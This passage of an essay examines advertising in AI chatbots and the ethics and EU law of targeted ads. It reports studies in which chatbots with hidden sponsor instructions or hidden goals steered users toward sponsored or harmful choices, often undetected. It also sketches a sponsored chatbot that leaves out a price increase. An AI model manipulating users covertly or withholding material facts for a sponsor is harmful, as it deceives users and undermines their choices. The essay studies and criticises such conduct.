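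Advertisers receive totals for impressions, clicks, spending and conversions. OpenAI says they never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, although an advertiser sees any messages that a user chooses to send it through an ad. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), several software companies now make it easier for advertisers to send their conversion records to OpenAI. As with Meta, the advertiser gets an aggregate report while the platform works with individual data, which at OpenAI can include what somebody wrote about their marriage or their debts.

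OpenAI also says that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's answers, and that ChatGPT cannot see the ads unless the user shares one with it. Outsiders cannot easily check this. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns of a future in which companies quietly optimise answers for profit, and suggests independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that work on ads and those that align the model. Keeping ads separate from answers, as OpenAI describes, would prevent advertisers from buying favourable answers, but the company would still have an incentive to steer conversations towards subjects that attract advertisers, which is a good reason to have the audits.

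### Conversations without ads

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, exclude many of the people whom a response model might otherwise exploit. The company says it does not place ads in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or a sensitive health condition, or in conversations about gambling or political campaigning. It bans ads for gambling, dating apps, alcohol and political causes, and allows ads for personal loans only from approved advertisers.

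Software can keep ads away from a grieving person only if it recognises the grief, which is the same trade-off as in the memory supplement example. A chatbot can do this more easily than a social network because people often tell it what is wrong. But someone who asks only which memory supplement is the best value has not mentioned any fear, and OpenAI allows ads for some widely sold supplements. OpenAI also says that a passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily rule out an ad.

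At the launch, OpenAI said that ads could not appear near health topics. Search Engine Journal reports that in April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. The marketing software company SE Ranking later found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. Questions about buying a product need not reveal an illness, so this figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rules, but those rules no longer keep ads away from all health topics.

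### Google, Meta and sponsored agents

Google puts ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google was extending them to ten more countries in October and promised to label them clearly. In the United States, ads can also appear when a user asks a follow-up question. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single answer for shoppers that contained four sponsored placements. With that many, there is little difference between an ad beside an answer and an ad within it.

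Google's separate Gemini chatbot may be the next to carry ads. A Google DeepMind job listing points to plans for ads based on users' conversations, according to Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a chat can influence advertising even if the chat itself contains no ads. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of ads.

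OpenAI is also testing an openly labelled version of the third form. *Reimagining advertising with AI*, its September 16 announcement, introduced "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that represent an advertiser and talk with users who click on its ad. OpenAI says this conversation is separate from the original one and from ChatGPT's independent answers (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). According to an early user cited in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type*, OpenAI builds a profile of the business from its website, and the advertiser writes instructions for the agent.

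A sponsored agent works much like a shop assistant, who is openly trying to make a sale. Labeling the agent as sponsored makes a real difference if the user still remembers the label ten messages later. OpenAI bans ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice, but any chatbot that answers fluently will feel a lot like ChatGPT.

### Whether people notice

For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers, and tested it with 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the ads and preferred answers with hidden ads. The chatbot had an advertising disclosure they could click, but they tried to change their ad settings by asking the chatbot instead. People seem to treat a chatbot as something to talk to, so a notice that works on a web page may not work as well in a chat.

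In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people notice advertising in chatbot conversations and whether it affects their choices. In two experiments, 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to promote these books, 61.2% of its users chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search engine with sponsored placements.

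Because the sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalogue, people would have chosen one about 20% of the time without promotion. The search placements therefore made very little difference, while the chatbot changed the choices of about 40% of people. Most participants did not notice the steering. Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect. Fewer than 10% of participants detected the steering when the model had instructions to hide its intent.

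This effect is many times larger than those in experiments with ordinary ads, but the two are not directly comparable. Participants were going to choose a book anyway, and many of the books were probably about equally attractive to them. Influencing which book someone takes is much easier than getting someone who doesn't want a book to buy one. Still, people often ask chatbots to help them choose between similar products, and a sponsor would pay to influence that choice.

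### An assistant with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could lead people towards options that were bad for them. They randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three assistants. One tried to help, one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same kind of goal plus established psychological tactics. Participants discussed financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict, and rated the options before and after the conversation. The table shows how many moved towards the harmful option.

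| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal made a large difference, but adding a list of tactics had no measurable further effect. A company that wanted to steer people would apparently not need a psychologist to write the instructions, because the model could generate its own tactics.

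The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by changing a rating. They might have been more careful with their own money, or asked a friend. More than a third moved towards the harmful financial option even after talking to the helpful assistant, so only the difference of about 25 percentage points can be attributed to the hidden goal.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

The largest experiments on conversational persuasion concern politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. They tested 19 models on 707 issues and measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far participants moved towards the position the model defended.

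A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points on average. Hackenburg and Margetts had similarly found that tailored messages did no better than generic ones.

Two other methods worked much better. Instructions on how to persuade raised the effect by up to 27%, and the best instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Further training for persuasion raised it by up to 51%. In one version of this training, a reward model learned from earlier conversations which replies had changed people's minds, then picked the most promising of several replies in each new conversation. As with AdLlama, the training data were the pooled responses of other people.

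The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, when GPT-4o was instructed to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, even though nobody had asked it to say anything false. A model seems to run out of accurate supporting facts when it has to produce many of them.

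Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a bigger role for personal information in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In short online debates with 900 participants, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had facts such as a participant's age and politics. Without those facts, it was not clearly more persuasive. The study was far smaller, so its estimate is less precise. For politics, the evidence suggests that a profile of the listener helps somewhat, but a good supply of arguments helps more.

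A chatbot may still gain a lot from what a person tells it. "Personalisation" in these experiments meant giving the model extra information about the participant, such as demographic facts, but every model could respond to what the participant wrote, with or without a profile. That may partly explain why conversations worked better than written messages. The conversations were also longer and contained more information, though, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

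### One person's words and everyone's data

What the user has written can improve the targeting of even a small ad below the answer. In the earlier example, the model used three facts about a woman's browsing and phone use to predict a 4.7% chance that she would subscribe to a meal kit. Suppose she now asks a chatbot for dinners that take twenty minutes, because her children are hungry by six. If the model has learned a weight of 1.5 for requests like this, her predicted action rate rises to 18%. At a bid of $20 per subscription, showing her the ad is worth $3.65 instead of $0.94.

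The weight still comes from other users, but the request is her own, and it is far more specific than a visit to a recipe site. The model may also infer things from it that she did not intend to share. For example, someone who asks how to halve all their recipes may have been through a divorce or a death. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that advertising systems may combine conversations with records of behaviour to infer things that people have not disclosed and would not expect a system to work out.

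The same report raises the possibility that language models could allow advertising with less personal data. A platform that can analyse the current conversation has less need for years of browsing history. ChatGPT comes close to this when personalisation is switched off, because it selects ads based on the current chat, as contextual advertising does with a web page. The user gives up less data overall, but the conversation the platform still uses may be the most revealing part of that data.

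OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with "clear goals", so some people who subscribe to a meal kit after seeing an ad there would probably have subscribed anyway. Some of OpenAI's early success stories don't account for this. One measurement company found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer through ChatGPT than through its search ads, but this figure is based on attribution, which can credit an ad for customers who would have signed up without it. Another measurement company reported a statistically significant lift for the wellness brand Dose, which is better evidence. In October, OpenAI was still exploring experiments that compare purchases between regions.

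### Reasons chosen for a sponsor

Once the chatbot speaks for a sponsor, it can use the woman's doubts as well as her needs. Suppose she says she gave up her last meal kit because of the packaging. A model trained to sell subscriptions might reply that this company's boxes are recyclable and its meals take eighteen minutes. It might leave out that the price doubles after the first month, because conversations that mentioned the price led to fewer subscriptions.

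Every statement a chatbot makes to promote a product may be true and relevant, and the user can check and reject each one. The exchange looks to her like open argument, but the model selected its reasons for their effect on sales, and she can't weigh the reasons it left out. Human salespeople also select reasons this way, though customers usually know whom they work for. Whether a hidden selection of true reasons counts as manipulation depends on how one defines manipulation.

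In experiments on political persuasion, models persuaded best when they supplied plenty of information. This suggests that a sponsored chatbot trained to sell might well come to sound like a patient, well-informed adviser rather than a pushy salesperson. It could show none of the usual warning signs of a sales pitch, such as flattery and artificial deadlines.

A user can hardly detect this from one conversation. Suppose the price increase comes up in 80 of 100 conversations about the meal kit with a neutral model, but in only 20 of 100 with a sponsored one. A user who hears nothing about the price could be talking to either model. An auditor could detect the difference by asking both models the same question a few hundred times and counting how often each reason appears. But the auditor would need access to a version of the model without the sponsor's instructions or training, which only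 the company that runs the chatbot can provide.

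## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Persuasion means influencing people by openly offering reasons that they can weigh and reject. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that a meal kit has cut his cooking time to twenty minutes and that she should try one. She can see what he wants, she can examine his reason, perhaps by asking how long he used to take, and he will drop the subject if she says no. He would no longer be persuading her in this sense if he hid that the company pays him for each new customer, gave her no reason she could check, or brought it up every evening until she gave in.

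Most ads meet these conditions only in part. People know that an ad is meant to sell them something, but they usually can't tell why the platform showed it to them. They can evaluate a price or a cooking time, but a picture of a happy family gives them no claim to evaluate. They can refuse by scrolling past, but the platform records this as an impression without a conversion and may show them the ad again the next day.

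An ad that falls short of persuasion isn't necessarily manipulative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may give smokers no new information and work mainly on their emotions, but are not clearly manipulative. Coercion differs from both persuasion and manipulation because it leaves a person only one acceptable option, which an ad rarely does. Influence isn't wrong in itself. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) gives the example of a passenger who warns a driver about an obstacle in the road. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and the answer determines which parts of an advertising system count as manipulative.

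### Rival accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily find it by asking what affected the decision. This matters because people can take an influence into account if they know about it. For example, a shopper who realises that the supermarket puts sweets by the till to tempt children can choose another queue.

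Susser and colleagues do not count nutrition labels as manipulation, because the labels help people make an informed choice. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may well be manipulating its customers, since it relies on a bias the customers don't notice. They add that such manipulation might still be justified if it does enough good.

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that manipulation can be open. On their account, anyone who undermines people's decision-making power in order to change their behaviour is manipulating them, for example by preying on their emotions or cognitive biases. Decision-making power is, roughly, the ability to choose among options in ways that advance one's own goals. Many weaknesses affect people just as strongly when they know about them, so a manipulator can exploit them openly.

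The philosopher Michael Klenk also rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. His *(Online) Manipulation* describes Zaire, an online marketer who is an expert in behavioural targeting. As she approaches her thirtieth birthday, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She had no plans to have children, and she recognises what the advertisers are doing and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision. This seems to be manipulation even though she recognises it, and if so, understanding manipulation does not always protect people from it.

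Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how the victim reacts. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a customer's pride and the customer sees through it. Susser and colleagues would say the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed. Klenk holds that the salesman acted manipulatively either way, and that it would be a mistake to conclude that the remedy for manipulation is to educate its victims.

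Klenk's own account, set out in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), is the indifference view. It holds that people act manipulatively if they choose a way of influencing someone without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has to do what the manipulator wants. The salesman would have talked about pride, fear or fuel consumption, whichever sold the car. The view does not imply that manipulation is always wrong, since parents often have to get small children to do things without explaining why.

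### The accounts applied to an advertising system

The table applies the three accounts to the working parts of an advertising system, and to an ad that simply informs.

| Part of the system | Hidden exploitation (Susser and colleagues) | Undermined decision-making (Benn and Lazar) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will subscribe | No | No | No |
| Choosing the audience by uplift | Only if it secretly exploits a weakness | Only if it exploits a weakness, secretly or not | Yes, if only the response counts |
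| Choosing the wording by A/B test | Only if the winning text secretly exploits a weakness | Only if the winning text exploits a weakness | Yes, if only the response counts |
| Chatbot with a hidden sponsor | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Ad that truthfully states a low price | No | No | Depends on why the advertiser chose it |

A prediction of a woman's action rate influences nobody if the platform never uses it. The accounts begin to disagree once the platform acts on its estimates.

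Uplift targeting selects people whose behaviour the ad will change, but the uplift estimate doesn't show how the ad changes it. A student who applies for aid because of a reminder and a gambler who returns to a casino because of a bonus can have the same uplift. Susser and colleagues, like Benn and Lazar, would need to know what the message did to each person's judgement to decide whether that person was manipulated. Klenk would need to know only how the sender chose the method. On Klenk's account, the student's reminder was also manipulative, although probably harmless, if the sender picked people and messages purely by their measured effect.

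Benn and Lazar think most online advertising matches products to people, which they regard as a familiar form of market segmentation. They make an exception for extreme cases, such as identifying depressed users and aiming products at their depression.

Like uplift, an A/B test can't show why the meal-kit ad with children won. If the ad worked by making parents feel guilty, Benn and Lazar could call it manipulative even if the parents knew how it was affecting them. On the hidden-influence account, it would be manipulative only if the parents could not easily have noticed the effect.

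Benn and Lazar suggest that influence can be morally problematic when it works better because the influencer conceals something. This further test does not require a definition of "manipulation". For example, the meal-kit company might tell careful shoppers that its boxes save money and tell richer ones that they are a luxury worth paying for. Each group might resist if it saw the other group's ad. A company can run the test by telling some people why they are seeing an ad and measuring whether the ad still works.

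The truthful price ad is the hardest case for the indifference view. Klenk discusses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because arguments win votes. On Klenk's view, she still acts manipulatively. By the same logic, a platform acts manipulatively when it shows readers a true price because it got more clicks than a picture of a puppy, even though they can check the price, compare it with others and decide against it.

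Klenk can reply that "manipulative" describes how the influencer chose the method, and that the reader's decision may still be sound. This reply is consistent, but it makes nearly all optimised advertising manipulative, so anyone who wants to restrict the harmful part needs another test to identify it. Klenk acknowledges a similar problem with generative AI, where the view might classify too many systems as manipulative.

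The sponsored chatbot that answers a woman's worry about packaging but leaves out that the price will double is probably manipulative under all three accounts. It hides its sponsor and exploits her trust in an adviser that seems neutral. It also withholds a fact she needs to choose by her own standards, and the sponsor trained it to select reasons by whether they lead to sales. This is a clearer case of manipulation than the picture of the children, even though the chatbot gives her far more information. As Carroll and colleagues point out, someone can manipulate with true statements alone, for instance by describing recent plane crashes to a person they want to keep from flying.

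### Whether anyone intends it

On the hidden-influence account, manipulation requires an intention, which may be hard to find in an advertising system. The advertiser wants sales, the platform wants revenue, and the model that selects the ad works with numbers and forms no opinion about the person.

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) illustrates the problem with a fictional social media user called Alice. One evening she sees several photos of her friends at parties and starts to feel dissatisfied with her own life. The next thing in her feed is an ad for concert tickets, and she buys two. The platform's algorithm had learned that people like her tend to click on such ads after seeing such photos. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at that moment, he would not have manipulated her, because he didn't know how she felt, but nobody at the platform knew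 how she felt either.

Graff considers whether the intention could belong to the company, its employees or the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence of them. Individual employees may not have intended or even foreseen the effect, because each worked on only a small part of the system. The idea that an algorithm has intentions is also highly controversial.

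Carroll and colleagues look for features of AI systems that researchers might be able to measure. They argue that ideas of manipulation by AI depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and they find difficulties with each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. AdLlama, Meta's ad-writing model, had this incentive because its training rewarded text that a reward model predicted people would click. A simple response model lacks it because its training rewards accurate predictions about past ad impressions. The pressure to influence people arises when the platform uses these predictions to select the most profitable ads. Carroll and colleagues warn that a company that keeps retraining and adjusting even a short-term predictor to increase profits may push it towards manipulation over the years.

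A system may not act on an incentive, so Carroll and colleagues add intent. A system has intent, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They don't claim that such a system has a mind. Henry Ashton, a co-author, has elsewhere proposed a more exact test. A system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

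An ad platform meets most of this test's conditions. It could have shown another ad, it receives a report of the conversion, and the conversion counts towards its objective. Whether it foresees causing the conversion depends on its model. Only an uplift model predicts the ad's effect, so a platform that uses one comes closer to intending to change the woman's behaviour.

Even an uplift model does not predict whether an ad will work by informing the viewer or by exploiting a fear. The platform could therefore intend the purchase, in Ashton's sense, without intending manipulation. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need not intend to manipulate, only to pursue an aim while being reckless about how to achieve it. A company that maximises conversions and never investigates why people convert would fit that description.

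Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Zaire fits neither description, because she does not accept the baby ads but they take away none of her options. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) respond to the same framework by treating covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation, since a guilt trip can be obvious to its target. It is also unclear what people have to be unaware of, since almost everyone knows that Facebook selects ads but hardly anyone knows why a particular ad appeared.

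Harm seems easier to recognise, and a platform could measure it by comparing debts, refunds or complaints between people who were shown the ads and a holdout group who weren't. People would still disagree about which changes count as harmful, particularly in politics. But treating all intentional influence as manipulation, regardless of harm, would be worse because, as Carroll and colleagues note, software that selects maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative.

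Several writers have tried to define manipulation without referring to the manipulator's state of mind. Klenk replaces intention with function. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whatever its designer intended. Graff describes a proposal by Jessica Pepp and others that an influence can be manipulative only if it occurred partly because it tends to have the effect it does. This condition distinguishes the ad from Brandon's invitation. Brandon would have written to Alice whatever her mood, but the platform showed her the ad at that moment because such moments produce clicks.

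Graff agrees with the direction of this proposal but objects that nobody can reliably explain the output of a large neural network. This objection is only partly convincing, because a platform that keeps the ads with the highest response rates can say in general why it kept an ad without tracing every weight in the model. Explaining how the ad gets its responses is much harder, and that explanation is needed to distinguish a price ad from one that works through guilt.

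Other writers focus on foreseeable harm instead of intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a system can inherit an intention from its designer, but also suggests asking whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as in cases of negligence. Graff similarly argues that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could have refrained from it. In the same way, whoever is responsible for asbestos in a building has wronged the people exposed to it, even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular cancer.

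This view suits advertising better than a search for a manipulator. Meta's internal documents reportedly said that people who click on scam ads see more of them. If that is true, the company can be responsible even if nobody there wanted it to happen, because a company that knows about a risk can be expected to reduce it. A company also cannot escape blame by avoiding research into its own effects, since Graff's standard covers risks it should have known about.

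On Graff's account, people can be wronged without anyone having manipulated them, and Graff takes no position on whether to use the word "manipulation". The drawback is that Graff has to explain what autonomy is, which Susser and colleagues could partly avoid by pointing to the hidden influence. For Graff, autonomy requires that people can act for good reasons and that their decisions fit their broader commitments. Both conditions are matters of degree, so people will disagree about how much risk is too much.

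### Stochastic manipulation

Most ads have only a tiny chance of changing what any one person does. Benn and Lazar call such influence "stochastic manipulation" when it reliably changes the behaviour of a group. "Stochastic" means involving chance.

Suppose a campaign shows an ad to 10 million people, and the ad raises the share who take the intended action by 0.2 percentage points. On average, each person had a 1 in 500 chance of being swayed. If the ad deterred nobody, it changed the behaviour of 20,000 people, but there is no way to tell which ones.

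Benn and Lazar argue that this does not gravely wrong the individuals, for two reasons. The stakes are usually low, since buying one brand instead of another makes little difference to most people's lives. The low chance that an ad will work also makes the wrong less serious, even for someone it does influence.

Manipulation wrongs its victim in two ways. It undermines their autonomy, and it shows disrespect by treating them as someone whose will the manipulator may override. If an attempt succeeds, the damage to autonomy is the same however likely success was. But Benn and Lazar think that an attempt with a small chance of success shows less disrespect than one that is sure to work.

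Benn and Lazar support this by assuming the opposite and deriving an implausible result. Suppose one manipulator is almost certain to succeed with Ben and does. Another tries a method with a 1 in 500 chance of success on 500 people, and it works only on Dana. Benn and Lazar hold that, when the chance of success is small, a failed attempt can't be much less wrong than a successful one, because the manipulator did the same thing in both cases. If the second manipulator wrongs Dana as seriously as the first wrongs Ben, then the other 499 people have complaints almost as serious as Ben's, which is hard to believe because nothing happened to them. So Dana must have a less serious complaint than Ben.

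The weak point is the claim that success makes little difference. If two drivers look at their phones and only one hits a child, many people believe that driver has done something much worse, although both took the same risk. If those people are right, Dana could have as serious a complaint as Ben while the other 499 have weak ones. Benn and Lazar's own account partly supports this answer, because only Dana's autonomy was damaged.

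Even if an ad has only a 1 in 500 chance of influencing each person, an advertiser who shows it to 10 million people is practically certain to influence thousands of them, without knowing which ones. If a food company sold 10 million meals knowing that one in 500 would make somebody ill, it could not tell a sick customer that it had hardly wronged her because her own risk was small. Benn and Lazar could accept this and still say that deliberately poisoning her would be worse. Their comparison is plausible, but it doesn't show that a low chance makes the wrong minor. The stakes have to be low too, and they aren't for a gambler who is trying to stop.

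An average can also hide people with a much higher chance of being moved. The same 20,000 changes could come from 200,000 people who each had a 10% chance and 9.8 million who had none. Uplift models are designed to find the susceptible group. As they improve, advertisers can less easily defend themselves by citing low odds, at least for the most susceptible people. Benn and Lazar judge the wrong by the probability that the manipulator expected. Oddly, this would favour a company that never investigated who was susceptible, because it would believe that everyone's chance was small.

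Jongepier and Wieland argue that companies and campaigns that manipulate people online act wrongly because they use them merely as means to an end. They reject the focus on odds and outcomes. An approach based on risk makes the moral verdict depend on whether the danger turns out to be real, whereas on their view the campaign could wrong all 10 million people, including the 9.98 million it failed to move. This avoids the puzzle about Dana, but it requires an agent who uses people merely as means, which brings back some of the difficulty about intention. It also has to explain why a truthful price ad, which a company also runs to make money, doesn't use its readers in the same way.

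### Power over a group

Benn and Lazar are less worried about individuals than about the power such influence gives to a few people. If an election is decided by 15,000 votes, a campaign that can bring 20,000 more supporters to the polls can decide the result, even though nobody controls any individual voter. This example is hypothetical, because experiments have not shown that political ads reliably have effects this large.

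Small effects can also accumulate in markets. Benn and Lazar give the example of nudging customers to buy products with an Amazon Prime badge. The nudge may benefit each customer, but the combined purchases help put Amazon's competitors out of business. No single buyer has much reason to resist, and buyers have no easy way to coordinate. Benn and Lazar therefore think stochastic manipulation exploits a weakness in how groups make decisions, as well as weaknesses in individuals.

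Newspapers and television have also given small groups of people influence over millions. Unlike them, an online platform can select its audience person by person and measure what works, while the public sees neither the selection nor the results. Benn and Lazar object strongly to this difference in knowledge. They compare it to a contaminated water supply that only one private company can test, where the company does not reliably publish its findings.

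The perception of manipulation can do damage even when the manipulation fails. Benn and Lazar illustrate this with the Cylons of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, human-looking robots that a central controller can reprogram. If people suspected that some of their fellow citizens were Cylons, they would find it hard to debate with anybody in good faith. People tend to think that online influence works on others but not on themselves, so it can weaken trust without changing many votes. Exaggerated claims about the power of advertising can spread the same suspicion, so its critics also have a reason to be careful.

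Much of the concern about power would remain even if nobody were manipulated. A campaign could move 20,000 people by sending true and relevant information only to its own supporters, and this would influence the election as much as manipulating them would. No individual would have a complaint about how the ad worked, but a better definition of manipulation would not settle whether the rules of political competition should allow the campaign such power.

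### Personalised and generic ads

Many critics believe that personalised ads threaten people's autonomy more than ads that everybody sees. In *Privacy, Autonomy and Personalized Targeting*, Whittlestone and Vold (2020) argue that threats to privacy are increasingly threats to autonomy too, because it is getting easier for companies to use the data they collect to influence people.

In *Is it getting too personal?*, Holmen (2023) compares two shops that want to sell more bread makers. One emails its ad to random addresses. The other uses data about people's online behaviour to send the ad to likely buyers, and displays the bread maker more prominently when they visit its website. Holmen examines several reasons for thinking that the second shop respects its customers' autonomy less, and rejects them all.

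A shoe shop assistant who remembers that a customer always wears laced shoes may offer him laces without asking permission to guess what he wants. Holmen sees no relevant difference between this guess and an algorithm's, which counts against the objection that customers never agreed to let the shop predict what they want. One possible difference is that the shoe customer can see how the assistant knows, while the buyer of the bread maker may have no idea how the shop does. This is an objection to secrecy rather than to prediction.

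Another argument against personalised ads is that they narrow people's choices by showing them only some products. Holmen replies that the other products remain on sale, and that nobody chooses with full information. An ad may even widen someone's options by telling them about a product they had not heard of.

Holmen then has both shops introduce a more expensive bread maker and always show it first, so that the ordinary one looks cheap. This trick exploits anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against one seen earlier. If it undermines autonomy, it does so in both shops. A personalised system might undetectably choose a different bias for each customer, but Holmen points out that an algorithm could also write a generic ad that exploits biases nobody can identify. AdLlama, which has no data about individual readers, comes close to this example. Holmen is therefore right that optimisation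 can hide how an influence works, even without personalisation.

The remaining reason is that personalised ads might exploit more people by reaching each person how and when they are most vulnerable. Holmen accepts that this would make personalised ads worse, but says it is an open empirical question whether companies will be able to use individual biases effectively. The experiments on tailored wording somewhat support this caution.

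The best answer to Holmen starts from this concession. A system can exploit more people just by choosing who sees an ad, without knowing anyone's biases or changing the ad's wording. In the memory supplement example, frightened people were ten times as likely to buy, and a browsing pattern helped the platform reach them. Suppose 5% of users have the pattern, each ad costs 10 cents to show, and each sale earns the seller $10. The table gives the results of showing the same ad to 100,000 people.

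| Who sees the ad | Frightened people reached | Frightened buyers | Other buyers | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 3,900 | 195 | About 480 | Loses about $3,200 |
| Users with the pattern | 40,000 | 2,000 | 300 | Gains $13,000 |

The personalised campaign sells the supplement to about ten times as many frightened people. It also makes a profit, whereas a seller who could reach only random users would soon stop. Personalisation may therefore determine whether the exploitative ad runs at all, an effect that would not show up in a comparison of two ads already running.

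These numbers are invented, and the same kind of selection can be harmless, as with the kitchen knife. A supplement seller could achieve something similar without personal data by advertising in a magazine for anxious pensioners. The answer therefore shows that selecting people by their response makes advertising worse when the response comes from a weakness, not that personalised ads are worse as such.

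Graff adds that algorithms, unlike everyday interactions, target individual weaknesses, and that this adds to the risks people already face. The added risk includes temptations that conflict with a person's own plans. A casino's billboard may tempt a man who has decided to give up gambling, but he passes it at the same place every day. A personalised system can learn that people with his history tend to respond to offers late on payday evenings, and send him a bonus then. He may choose as freely at that moment as he would in front of the billboard, but over a year he will have to resist at many more of the moments when he is least able to.

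Holmen expects people to push back against such ads, because research has found that ads work less well when people recognise that a company has used their personal information inappropriately. This defence works only if people notice the misuse. Personalisation also makes it harder for anybody else to help. When a supplement company puts a frightening ad on a billboard, doctors, competitors and journalists see it too, whereas a personalised ad may appear mainly to people who are likely to buy. According to Carroll and colleagues, companies may produce so many versions of what people see that they cannot monitor them all, or recover them later when somebody complains.

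## What the law restricts in targeted advertising

Lawmakers can restrict an ad without agreeing on what counts as manipulation. European Union (EU) law mostly controls the data used to target ads, but some of its rules address how ads influence people, and one regulation covers only political ads. The table lists the main laws. Where a fine has two limits, the higher one applies.

| Law | Applies since | Do its limits on ads depend on personal data? | Maximum fine |
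|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | Yes | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | February 2024 (2023 for the largest platforms) | Yes, for its bans on targeting | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, bans on manipulation and exploitation | February 2025 | No | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | No | Varies by country |
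| Regulation on political advertising | October 2025 | Yes, for its limits on targeting | 6% of annual income or turnover |

A modified version of the memory supplement example shows what each law covers. Suppose the platform trains its model on the pooled data of volunteers, with differential privacy, and sends the finished model to every user's phone. The phone applies the model to its stored browsing history, shows the winning ad and adds any purchase to an encrypted total. The platform holds no record of any user, but people who visit health forums late at night still see most of the supplement ads.

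### Rules on data

The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their health, interests or behaviour. A company can profile people for advertising if it has a legal basis, usually consent or a "legitimate interest", meaning a reason for using the data that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest for personalised ads if users had not consented.

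Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including data on health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. The data policy think tank CIPL (2026) notes that the court has extended these rules to data from which a company could infer such facts with enough confidence.

The model in the supplement example is probably anonymous, so the GDPR would not cover it. But the phone uses personal data when it applies the model to somebody's history. The platform may be legally responsible for that use even though it never sees the history, because the court has held that a company can share responsibility for data it cannot access. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a company also generally needs consent to read information stored on a person's phone.

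These laws therefore apply to the system, but many of their restrictions may no longer apply once a user presses "accept". The health forums are a bigger problem for the platform, since visits to them could count as sensitive data. The platform could stop using those visits and use late-night browsing and brain-training games instead. The model might still find many of the same people, much as Facebook's lookalike tool could still produce biased audiences after it stopped using age and gender.

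The law firm Freshfields suggests that manipulative personalisation could breach the GDPR's principle of fairness. Regulators could use this principle against the supplement campaign even if every user had consented, though they would have to decide what makes an ad unfair.

The DSA is stricter about sensitive data and minors. An online platform may not show ads based on profiling with sensitive data, even with explicit consent, or use profiling to show ads to anyone it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) also counts transparency requirements among the law's specific rules for advertising. Platforms must tell users the main factors that determined why they saw an ad.

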